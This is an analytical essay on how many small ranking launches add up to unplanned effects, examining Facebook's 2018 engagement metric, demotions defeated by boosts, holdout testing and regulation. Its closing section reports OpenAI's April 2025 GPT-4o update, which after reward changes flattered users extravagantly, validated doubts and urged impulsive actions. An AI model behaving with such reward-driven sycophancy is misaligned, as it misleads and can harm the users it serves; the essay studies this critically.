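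The 2018 change to Facebook's feed was deliberate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, chose it and staff tested it as a whole, so it isn't drift, even if it had consequences nobody wanted. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that product managers had a new goal, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, told users that the feed would now favour posts that led to conversations. A spokeswoman told Metz that this wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. Before the launch, Facebook tested the new metric at three different strengths.

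### What happened after the launch

The change succeeded on the measures Facebook cared about most. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that people were spending more time looking at their feeds. Both could be true, since the feed is only part of Facebook.

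But by April 2018, the company had found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had switched 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. In surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that raising MSI no longer increased visits. A year of launches might have used up the changes that raised both, but users' habits might also have changed.

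Publishers noticed the new incentives quickly. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a BuzzFeed article about things white people are "guilty of saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed. If the formula treated all those comments as significant, they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes from the same people. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

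Some publishers kept the same strategy. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* drew on interviews at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters. Many were frustrated by Facebook's frequent changes but still put most of their social media effort into Facebook.

Political parties complained too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from making 50% of its posts negative to 80%, and that the team said this was because of the new formula. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

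These are the parties' own accounts, and a separate analysis of Polish posts, published in a Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), supports them only in part. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative when it lost elections in 2015, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, which leave out much of the parties' online fighting.

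Even if the formula had made every party angrier, that alone wouldn't be aggregate drift, because the feed could still be making the same trade-offs among angrier posts. Facebook's small tests before the launch couldn't have measured the parties' response, as with other changes that creators adapt to.

### Evidence from outside Facebook

*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) used data from Meta on how often people in five political groups saw and shared links between 2017 and 2019. One measure, how much more likely a reshare was to reach people with similar politics, rose by 117% at the time of the 2018 change. Engagement also moved from reliable mainstream news outlets to less reliable ones, and people became more likely to reshare news from outlets that shared their politics.

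Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, used surveys from Italy and the United States to look for effects on people's opinions. After the change, people who got political information online, and from Facebook in particular, became more likely than others to report extreme positions. They also became more hostile toward the other side. Experiments in 2020 that changed the feed or removed reshares for three months had found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those tests were too short, and that changing the feed of a few volunteers can't reproduce the effect of changing everyone's.

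Both studies rely on timing. Mosseri had said the updates would arrive over several months, and anything else Facebook launched in early 2018 happened at almost the same time. The studies may therefore have measured the combined effect of the new metric and many smaller launches, which neither can separate. The same problem affects a study of local party pages described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't tell what had caused the rise without seeing the algorithm.

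Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades. That is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address whether the feed came to favour more divisive posts.

### How much the angry reaction mattered

Merrill and Oremus's headline led many readers to think Facebook had singled out anger for extra weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five emoji reactions had the same weight, and that the article mentioned the later reductions only far down. This criticism is fair, although Techdirt's rewrite wrongly states that Facebook cut only the angry reaction to 4 points in 2018, when the company cut all five.

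The Cato Institute added that people used "love" far more often than "angry". An internal document from 2020 lists weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points per reaction, "love" would contribute 55 billion points and "angry" about 2.1 billion, so "angry" reactions would account for less than 2% of the points from these three signals.

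But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with political or health misinformation and on toxic political posts. A signal that hardly affects most of the feed can still give such posts a large advantage.

Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces an early message in which a Facebook employee asked whether weighting reactions at five times a like would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. A colleague replied that it was possible. In April 2019 the company began demoting posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions, and by July employees were proposing to count each "angry", "wow" or "haha" as one like or as nothing. Managers dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the company preferred not to treat some emotions as better than others.

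Facebook finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero in autumn 2020, after research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public. Data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. The company adjusted other weights at around the same time, so those changes may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that Facebook could have made this change earlier with little loss of activity.

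The cut to reshares may have backfired. Comments kept a high weight, and until autumn 2020 even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, while a reshare counted as 1.5. Lowering the value of reshares made comments relatively more important. Narayanan argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this probably helped posts designed to provoke comments, but he says nobody can be sure without more documents.

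### Boosts that defeated demotions

The size of the scores is the clearest sign of unplanned accumulation. Facebook limited the spread of posts it considered harmful by cutting their scores, by 50% to 90% according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion.

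Halving a post's score moves it below a rival only if it had less than twice the rival's score. A 90% cut works only if it had less than ten times as much. Take 300 as a typical score, and suppose that a live video would also score 300 before its multiplier:

| Post | Score | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical post | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| Live video, multiplier 60 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
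| Live video, multiplier 600 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Most extreme post | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

A typical post loses its place after either cut, but the most extreme post stays at the top after both. It would take 22 successive halvings to bring its score below 300. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Facebook lowered the cap on live video after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, but a fully boosted video would still score well above a typical post after a 90% cut.

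Such scores must have been rare. If the average of a few hundred was an ordinary mean of about 300, at most three scores in ten million could have been a billion. But the feed scores hundreds of posts for each of its users, so there could still have been hundreds of thousands of these scores. A test of the demotions might also have looked successful, because most of the demoted posts did fall. The posts that escaped were the ones with the highest predicted engagement.

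This fits the definition of aggregate drift fairly well. Facebook approved boosts to increase interaction and demotions to reduce harm, and no one seems to have decided that the most heavily boosted harmful posts should be exempt from demotion. Each part worked as its designers had intended, so this wasn't a software fault like the one of 2021 to 2022.

The published accounts don't explain how the extreme scores arose, so it is unclear how many launches were involved, which weakens the case as an example of aggregate drift. A post with a score of 300 would pass a billion after 22 boosts that each doubled its score, or after only three that multiplied it by 600, 600 and 10. If a few very large multipliers were responsible, the problem is better described as a design without a ceiling, which one careful reviewer could have corrected.

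### Sorting choices from drift

Several other harms continued because executives decided against fixing them. One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, favoured posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In spring 2020 Facebook removed it for political and health posts, after tests showed this reduced false content. In April the head of the team responsible asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in her notes that he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

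Facebook sometimes rejected changes for political reasons. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, describe a post from August 2019 about a plan to favour high-quality news. Facebook dropped the plan partly to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives. In early 2021, the company trained a model to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one.

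| Episode | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 change to MSI | Deliberate decision | Zuckerberg announced it, and staff tested it as a whole |
| Keeping downstream MSI for most posts | Deliberate decision | Zuckerberg put MSI ahead of a wider remedy |
| Lower traffic for publishers | Foreseen trade-off | Facebook had warned that it was likely |
| More weight for controversial posts through reactions | Foreseen trade-off | Employees raised the risk, and managers later rejected lower weights |
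| Angrier posts from publishers and parties | Side effect of one large launch | They adapted to the new incentives |
| Failed demotions of very high-scoring posts | Probably unplanned accumulation | Boosts and demotions had separate purposes |
| Fewer personal posts | Possibly unplanned accumulation | One employee's theory would explain it, but nobody has tested it |

The categories overlap in practice. Merrill and Oremus say Facebook habitually gave new features very high weights so that people would adopt them. Facebook chose each of these weights, but each one also reduced the relative influence of older signals. After enough new features, a like could lose most of its influence without anyone deciding that likes should matter less. Emoji reactions and live video fit this pattern, although two examples are too few to show its extent.

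Facebook's choice of MSI as the target metric was deliberate too, but the people who chose it couldn't have reviewed all the launches it would later be used to justify. One researcher tried turning off autoplay videos, hoping people would write more posts of their own. This immediately reduced MSI and shortened visits, which would have made it difficult to do for everyone. Facebook had adopted MSI partly to encourage original posts, yet the drop in MSI counted against this attempt to encourage them. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the switch to MSI might backfire.

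Comparing the ranked feed with an unranked one at two dates comes closer to measuring a change in the effective objective. *Ranking by engagement* gives results from a 2018 test in which Facebook mostly switched ranking off. After ten days, MSI was about 20% lower, people spent 3% less time on Facebook, and they saw about 15% fewer political posts. The share of politics in their feeds seems to have fallen as well. In 2020, by contrast, a chronological feed raised that share by 15%. Ranking therefore seems to have increased the share of politics in 2018 and reduced it in 2020.

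A deliberate change explains that reversal more simply than thousands of small launches would. In the months before the 2020 election, Facebook began limiting political content throughout the feed, mostly without announcing it. The tests also differed in length and design, and the 2018 version kept some ranking rules in place. The comparison is good evidence that the feed's treatment of politics changed, but it does little to show that drift was the cause.

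### What the leaked documents cannot show

Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that journalists were "cherry-picking" quotations from leaked material. He argued that some proposed remedies had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, so rejecting them didn't mean ignoring research. The concern about selection is serious because Haugen had worked on a team concerned with harm to politics and public life, so her documents probably contain more about failures than about ordinary successful launches. But Clegg gave no launch results or weights that would show what a complete record looks like.

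Readers outside the original group of journalists and officials have had access to even fewer of the documents. A committee reviewed and redacted the documents before Gizmodo published them in batches, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Two parts of a five-part series on the MSI metric are missing because they contain sensitive information.

The published accounts also differ on details. Metz gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz list some replies at 5 and others at 30. Narayanan's reconstruction of the formula has no separate weights for types of post, but Merrill and Oremus report a multiplier of up to 600 for live video. Few of the documents date from after the first half of 2020, so later changes to the weights are mostly unknown.

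Public data can extend the record past 2021, but it can't identify the launches behind a change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. The paper attributes this to targeted suppression of news. The size and direction of the fall are consistent with a deliberate policy, but reactions alone can't show how many launches produced it or whether anyone approved their combined effect.

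The main gap in the evidence is a full list of launches. Facebook told Metz that it "continually updated and refined" the formula, and the press accounts describe perhaps a dozen of those updates, mostly the controversial ones. The minimum integrity holdout measured the combined effect of some quality terms, not of all launches. Without a record of the other launches and their effects, nobody outside the company can tell whether the small changes mostly cancelled out or pushed the feed in the same direction as the large ones.

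## Measuring the total and limiting it

Unlike outside researchers, a platform has a full list of its launches and an estimated effect for each. Adding up these estimates usually overstates the total effect.

### Why reported gains add up to too much

An estimated effect is the true effect plus a random error. In the running example, the true effects on the target metric and the errors both follow a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.05%. If a test shows a gain of 0.1%, the true effect might be 0.08% with a lucky error of 0.02%, or 0.02% with a lucky error of 0.08%. These explanations are equally likely because the two curves are identical, and the same holds for any other pair that swaps the two values. The true effect is therefore, on average, half the measured gain, or 0.05%.

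The same reasoning applies to every estimate, large or small, so whatever threshold the company sets, the estimated gains of its launches will add up, on average, to twice the true gain. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. The thousand launches in the example raise the target metric by about 28%, but the gains in their launch reports would add up to 56%.

The overstatement is worse if the errors are larger than the true effects. The real share of an estimate is sT² / (sT² + e²), the bracketed factor in Cunningham's formula, so if errors are twice as large as the effects, only a fifth of each estimate is real. Nobody can observe sT directly, but Cunningham gives a shortcut for working out how much to shrink the estimates from the share of a company's tests that are significant in either direction. If that share is 5%, luck alone would explain the results, and every estimate should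 shrink to zero. His formula implies cutting estimates by half if about 17% of tests are significant, by 43% if 20% are, and by 12% if 50% are.

Airbnb compared the summed effects of its experiments with the total effect measured in a holdout. According to GrowthBook, a company that sells testing software, the simple sum was twice the holdout's figure. After a correction for the winner's curse, it was still 1.3 times the holdout's figure. Fading effects, launches that competed with one another or an imperfect correction could each explain the remaining gap.

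Amazon's correction was much larger than Airbnb's, which removed about a third of the simple sum. In *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, Kessler corrected the total for Amazon's 2023 tests that met a standard launch rule and got 41% of the simple sum. The correction varied a lot between the 12 product groups, with one keeping 58% of its reported gain and another only 20%, so a company that gives staff and money to the groups with the largest reported gains may be rewarding noisy tests. Kessler had no holdout to check the 41% against, and the calculation assumes that launches don't interact.

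Meta had repeated 167 experiments on new samples, so it could check corrected estimates against the repeats. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that shrinking all the first estimates by one common rule brought them 12% closer to the repeats, on average. The paper's own method, which shrinks large estimates less, brought them 21% closer. When effects and errors are equally spread, the common rule keeps half of every estimate. The new method keeps a third of an estimate that is one standard error from zero, and 87% of one that is five standard errors away. This suits a company with thousands of tiny effects and an occasional very large one. Repeating every experiment would make a correction unnecessary, but Mudd and colleagues call that prohibitively expensive.

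No correction suits every purpose. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several and found that the raw estimate does best when the versions in a test differ a lot, and that choosing the winner with some users and measuring it with others works better when the versions are nearly the same. A correction can also make a single estimate so imprecise that a manager can't tell whether the winner beats the baseline. Since only the choice of version affects users, a company could sensibly use raw estimates to choose versions and correct the estimates when adding them up.

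Shrinking an estimate toward zero never changes its sign, but a correction that also uses the estimated effects on other metrics can turn an estimated gain into an estimated loss. Coey and Cunningham tried such a correction on 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, and it cut the squared error by 44% compared with the raw estimates. They estimated that launching every change with a positive corrected estimate would have produced a 40% higher total gain than selecting by the raw estimates. Like more precise tests, though, better selection on a target metric does not remedy drift.

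Correcting the target metric is easier than correcting a metric that played no part in the decisions, where the usual correction can go badly wrong. In the earlier case where errors in the two metrics correlated at 0.6, the estimates for quality added up to a gain of about 11%. Halving that total gives a gain of 5.6%, but quality had really fallen by 5.6%. The correction works only if it accounts for both estimates and the error they share. Mudd and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in simulations where a company chose launches on two metrics but corrected only one.

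### How a cumulative holdout works

A holdout avoids these calculations by comparing people who have all the launches with people who have none of them. The online marketplace Etsy runs one every quarter, and Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* describes the steps:

1. At the start of the quarter, Etsy sets aside 8% of its traffic, which gets none of the quarter's tests or launches.
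2. Teams run their tests on the other 92% and release the successful changes to all of it.
3. When the quarter ends, Etsy randomly splits the traffic it held back. For several weeks, one half gets all the adopted changes together and the other half keeps the old version.
4. The difference between the halves is the combined effect, which Etsy compares with the sum of the separate estimates.

The winner's curse doesn't affect this result, because Etsy chose the launches using other people's data. Interactions between the launches are included as well.

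GrowthBook's design skips the split and compares the holdout with a sample of ordinary users, who were exposed to changes throughout the period, including tests that failed. This comparison is closer to the long-run effect defined earlier. In Etsy's design, people see a quarter's worth of changes at once, so the comparison may include a large novelty effect.

Facebook's teams used longer periods, setting aside 1% to 5% of people at the start of each half-year (Coleman, 2021, *Introducing Holdouts*). According to GrowthBook, teams at X did much the same, then spent the following quarter only measuring while the next holdout ran. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* recommends the same kind of comparison.

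A holdout measures the total change much more precisely than adding up the results of separate tests. Suppose an ordinary test gives 2.5% of users to each of its two groups and measures quality with a standard error of 0.1%. A 5% holdout, compared with everyone else, then has a standard error of about 0.05%. Adding up the estimates from 1,000 separate tests would give a standard error of 3.2%, even without the winner's curse, because their errors accumulate. A total loss of 5.6% would be more than 100 standard errors with the holdout, but less than two with the summed estimates.

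Smaller companies need to hold out a larger share of their users to get the same precision. If the online shop whose visitors spend $1.25 on average had 10 million visitors, a 1% holdout would measure average spending with a standard error of 1.5%, and a 5% holdout would reduce that to 0.7%. Martini, who was an economist at LinkedIn before joining the testing company Eppo, advises against 1% holdouts for companies without Facebook's scale (*Holdouts*, 2023).

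Keeping users in a holdout also costs money. If half a year of launches gradually raises visits by 2%, a platform with a 5% holdout loses about 0.05% of its visits during that time and 0.1% while it measures the result. Setting aside 8% of traffic makes the standard errors of all other tests about 4% larger. The largest expense may be engineers' time, since they have to keep the old code working. Staff may also need separate instructions for helping users who still have it.

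Martini says holdouts usually show a smaller total than the sum of the launch reports, and occasionally show that a whole series of successful tests achieved nothing or did harm. In his view, a company should celebrate if its holdout confirms 80% of that sum, while 20% suggests something is wrong with how it tests. These are one practitioner's rules of thumb. Martini, GrowthBook and Statsig, where Coleman works, all sell software that runs holdouts.

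### What a holdout misses

Most holdouts exist to check whether launches produced the gains that teams reported. Etsy uses its results for financial planning, and GrowthBook advises companies to pick two to four long-run metrics, such as revenue or retention. Analysts won't learn from a holdout that the share of angry posts has risen unless they compute it for both groups. They can sometimes do this later from stored records, but they have to ask people whether they enjoy their feed while the holdout is running.

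The comparison also leaves out some launches. Etsy releases certain changes to everyone, for instance when engineers can't maintain two versions of the code for a whole quarter. It also releases to everyone many launches that showed little or no effect in their own tests, which it regards as noise that obscures the effect of the successful ones. These launches are among the most interesting for someone looking for drift.

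Each new holdout starts from the current version. In the running example, 250 launches a quarter lower quality by 1.4%. A company that tolerated a drop of up to 2% would pass every quarterly check and be 16% down after three years. It could detect this decline by multiplying the twelve quarterly results, because each quarter begins roughly where the last one ended. The combined standard error would be only about 0.2%. But this calculation would miss part of any slow effect. If an effect takes 30 days to reach half its size, a four-week comparison like Etsy's captures 48% of it, and the rest goes unmeasured because everyone then has the change.

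People in a holdout also share a network with everyone else, so a holdout misses the same effects of scale as an ordinary test. In the earlier example of sarcastic replies, a holdout would still show a gain of 0.1% for a launch that caused a loss of 0.1%. Martini describes a series of tests in which each new version takes bookings or attention away from the baseline group, so every launch looks like a gain but the total never rises. A holdout has the same error because it is also an A/B test.

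A holdout can also distort other tests. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers changes that apply to a connection between two people. If either person is in the holdout, the connection has to keep the old version. With a 5% holdout, someone in a small test therefore gets the new version on only about 95% of their connections, so a simple comparison understates its effect by about 5%.

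Holdouts have no clean way to handle trained models. If the holdout keeps an old model, its predictions get worse as its training data ages, which makes the new version look better than it is. Martini proposes training both groups' models on comparable data. But nearly all recent data comes from people who see the new ranking, so the old ranking's model then learns from behaviour that the launches produced. Any feedback from retraining therefore affects both groups, and the difference between them doesn't show it.

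A holdout hardly works for people who aren't logged in, because a site identifies them by a cookie. When the cookie expires or they change devices, they may end up in the other group. This is less of a problem for a social feed than for a search engine.

A holdout measures the combined effect of all launches, and dividing that total among them raises the problems described earlier. A company can narrow down the source of the effect with separate holdouts for each team or page, as Etsy has considered, but each holdout then covers fewer changes and leaves out the interactions between teams. Martini suggests looking for faults in the testing process instead of trying to find the launch responsible.

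### Other ways to measure and limit the total

The other available measures deal with different parts of the problem, and companies have used some of them much more than others:

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed old version | Drift over several holdout periods | Small groups on chronological or mostly unranked feeds at Facebook and Twitter |
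| Yearly budget for losses | Losses too small for a single test | None found |
| Re-testing or removing old changes | Launches whose effects have faded or reversed | Six ranking terms at Instagram |
| One exchange rate between metrics | Teams whose trades undo one another | Recommended by Cunningham; no company-wide use found |
| Scheduled review of the whole formula | Changes that nobody sees together | EU law requires something similar |
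| User surveys | Qualities that usage data don't capture | Facebook |

A chronological feed is a good fixed baseline because it has no trained models to go out of date. If the ranked feed shows 10% more angry posts than the chronological one this year and 25% more in two years, the ranking probably favours them more than it did. Researchers can't tell from the comparison whether anyone planned the change, as the figures on politics in Facebook's feed showed.

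A company could also save its old formula and use it to score today's posts alongside the current one. Users would not have to see the old ranking. Because both formulas would score the same posts, small differences would be easy to detect, as they are when Meta tests processor use on recorded requests. The comparison would show directly what the ranking has come to favour, but not how people respond. Like reversing old launches, this would be easier for weights than for prediction models.

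### A budget for losses

A company can set a budget for how much of a guardrail metric it is willing to lose in a year. If the budget is 2% and the company plans 200 launches, an equal split allows each launch to lose 0.01%. For a test to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless change loses less than this, its standard error must be 0.01% / 2.8, or about 0.0036%. A test whose standard error is now 0.1% would need almost 800 times as many users.

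So the company can't enforce the budget launch by launch. Adding up the 200 estimates doesn't help much, since the total would have a standard error of 1.4% and the winner's curse could bias it. A holdout with a standard error of 0.05% could measure the total precisely enough. The company might allow the metric to fall by 0.5% a quarter and, whenever the estimated total fell below about −0.4%, hold back any further changes that seemed to lower the metric.

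Cunningham points out that when a limit applies at the end of a period, a team faces no penalty for losses until it gets near the limit. Once there, it can launch a change that improves its target metric but harms the guardrail metric only if it expects a later launch to make up the loss. The team therefore trades one metric for another based on how much further loss the limit allows, rather than on what the metrics are worth. He adds that penalties in real companies are usually mild enough to soften this effect.

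### One price for each metric

Cunningham prefers fixed exchange rates between metrics. In his example, a company might value a 1% change in daily users, a 2% change in the time each spends, and a 5% change in how common bad content is equally. Suppose a launch raises daily users by 0.03% and bad content by 0.2%. At these rates, the extra bad content is as bad as losing 0.2% / 5 = 0.04% of daily users, which outweighs the gain, so the launch should fail. It might still pass under a rule that requires one significant gain and no significant loss, only because the company measures bad content less precisely than daily users.

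A fixed rate stops the cycles in which teams undo one another's work. It can also stop the slower drift caused by selecting on one metric, even if the other metric has a small weight. In the earlier example, a thousand launches raised the target metric by 28% and lowered quality by 5.6%. Suppose the company instead chose launches by a score in which quality counts a fifth as much as the target. Even if it measured quality with a standard error of 0.1%, twice the error for the target, quality would stay level on average and the target would still rise by 26%. If the errors correlated at 0.6, the target would rise by 24%.

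The weight of one fifth comes from the formula −r × sT / sQ, which is 0.2 in this example. Few companies know r well enough to calculate the weight, but they can start with a guess, measure quality in the next holdout, and raise the weight if quality has fallen. Keeping quality level is only one possible aim, and somebody has to decide how much to value quality.

Cunningham says technology companies often give their teams a goal and a guardrail instead of exchange rates between metrics. He would still accept this in the middle of an organization, but he thinks simple exchange rates would suit executives, who care about all the metrics at once, and engineers, whose changes are too small for the limits to matter.

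### Re-testing what is already live

A second test of an old launch uses new data, so the luck that helped the launch win the first time doesn't carry over. It also measures the launch's effect on the current product rather than on the product as it was at launch. Instagram's re-tests of six ranking terms are the clearest published example.

But re-testing on the target metric doesn't stop drift. Suppose the company in the running example re-tests all 1,000 launches, averages the two estimates for each, and removes the roughly 167 changes whose average is negative. The total gain on the target metric rises from 28% to 30%, but the loss of quality also grows, from 5.6% to 6.1%, because the second round selects on the same metric as the first. To limit the loss, the company has to include quality in the re-test.

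Cunningham describes a permanent form of re-testing that he calls weather stations. For each weight in the formula, a third of users get a slightly higher value, a third get a slightly lower one, and the rest keep the current value. The company monitors the three groups continuously and decides once a month whether to change the weight. He recommends this mainly because it is simple, having seen several more ambitious tuning projects fail or find no worthwhile improvement. The company could also use the groups to keep tracking how each weight affects any other quality it measures.

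Martini recommends extending the individual test for a launch whose effect might reverse, since a holdout can't isolate a single change. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. But their participants agreed that no platform could run tests long enough to observe the long-term outcomes it cares about.

### Reviews and surveys

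Some problems, such as the missing ceiling on Facebook's scores, are easier to find by inspecting the formula and its output than by running another test. A yearly review could compare the current weights with those of a year or two earlier, expressing each as a number of likes, and show which posts gained and lost the most. Reviewers would then have to say whether they would have approved the whole change as one proposal, a question Kahn's travellers were never asked. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launches needs to run the review.

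Surveys are useful for measuring qualities that people can report but don't reveal through clicks. Facebook used them before and after its switch to MSI. They are precise enough to measure the combined effect of many launches in a holdout. Suppose half of all users say their time on a platform was worthwhile, and a year of launches lowers that share by 5.6%, to 47.2%. With 10,000 answers from each group, the difference of 2.8 percentage points would be about four standard errors. The average launch changes the share by less than three thousandths of a point, which is far too little for any survey to detect. Surveys also miss people who have stopped using the platform, and those who remain may have become used to a worse feed.

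### What the law says about small changes

Laws that apply only to large changes can let any number of small ones through. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to cover both. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to such things as elections, public health and the wellbeing of minors. They must do this at least once a year, and also before introducing a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks.

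The second requirement would probably have covered Facebook's switch to MSI, but it would hardly ever cover an ordinary ranking launch, and certainly not one that lowers a quality by 0.0056%. The yearly assessment is therefore the only part that covers accumulated changes. Its scope is wide enough, since companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects the risks. But the article doesn't require them to compare the current ranking with last year's, keep a holdout or report the combined effect of their launches. A company could describe its current risks accurately every year without anyone noticing how they had changed. The article does require companies to keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so a regulator could make the comparison if those documents contain the right measurements.

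US rules for medical devices deal with the baseline more directly. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In guidance issued in 2017, the Food and Drug Administration tells makers to compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, even if they have altered the device several times since, and to consider the cumulative effect of those changes.

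This would make a large difference for a feed. Suppose a platform needs outside approval for any change that lowers a quality by more than 2%, and each of its launches lowers it by 0.3%. No launch would ever need approval if the platform compared it with the current version, but the seventh would if the platform compared it with the last approved version, because the total decline would have reached 2.1%. The platform would need something like a holdout to measure that total, whereas a device maker can often test the old and new versions side by side on a bench.

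The American approach still leaves two gaps. The maker usually judges whether its changes are significant, and keeps a record of its reasons. Each new clearance also sets a new baseline, and the device used for comparison may have been cleared because it resembled an older one. A long enough chain of such clearances can produce the same gradual decline that medical researchers call biocreep.

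## Chatbot updates and experiments run by AI agents

Companies that run AI chatbots also test changes on small groups of users before releasing them to everyone. OpenAI has described a case in which several changes that looked good individually seem to have caused problems when combined.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier and updated several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), teams working on these updates often tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into one new model and evaluated it for launch.

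The last stage of training resembles a ranking formula. The model produces answers to a question, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

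The combined model did well in offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

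The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some testers found the behaviour slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The launch checks did not test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. Managers weighed good test results against the testers' doubts and decided to launch.

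OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained right away about the model's absurd praise, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

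OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run trials with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates.

### How firmly OpenAI established the cause

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

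For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.10 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.06 after one change and by 0.02 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery. The changes have additive effects on the score, but they interact in their effect on behaviour. Removing any one of them would fix the problem, so using the removal method described earlier would attribute the whole problem to each change. Real scores vary from question to question, which would make the switch more gradual.

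To confirm its explanation, OpenAI could have trained a model with each combination of the changes, or eight models for three changes. It reported no such comparison in its account. It wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

Later reporting suggests a simpler cause than an interaction between changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If the weight on user feedback was enough to cause the flattery, the interaction mattered little, but both explanations could be partly right.

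On either explanation, the April update was a single launch with a large side effect, since reviewers looked at the combined model and approved it in one decision. It therefore isn't a clear case of aggregate drift.

The series of updates before it looks more like drift. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

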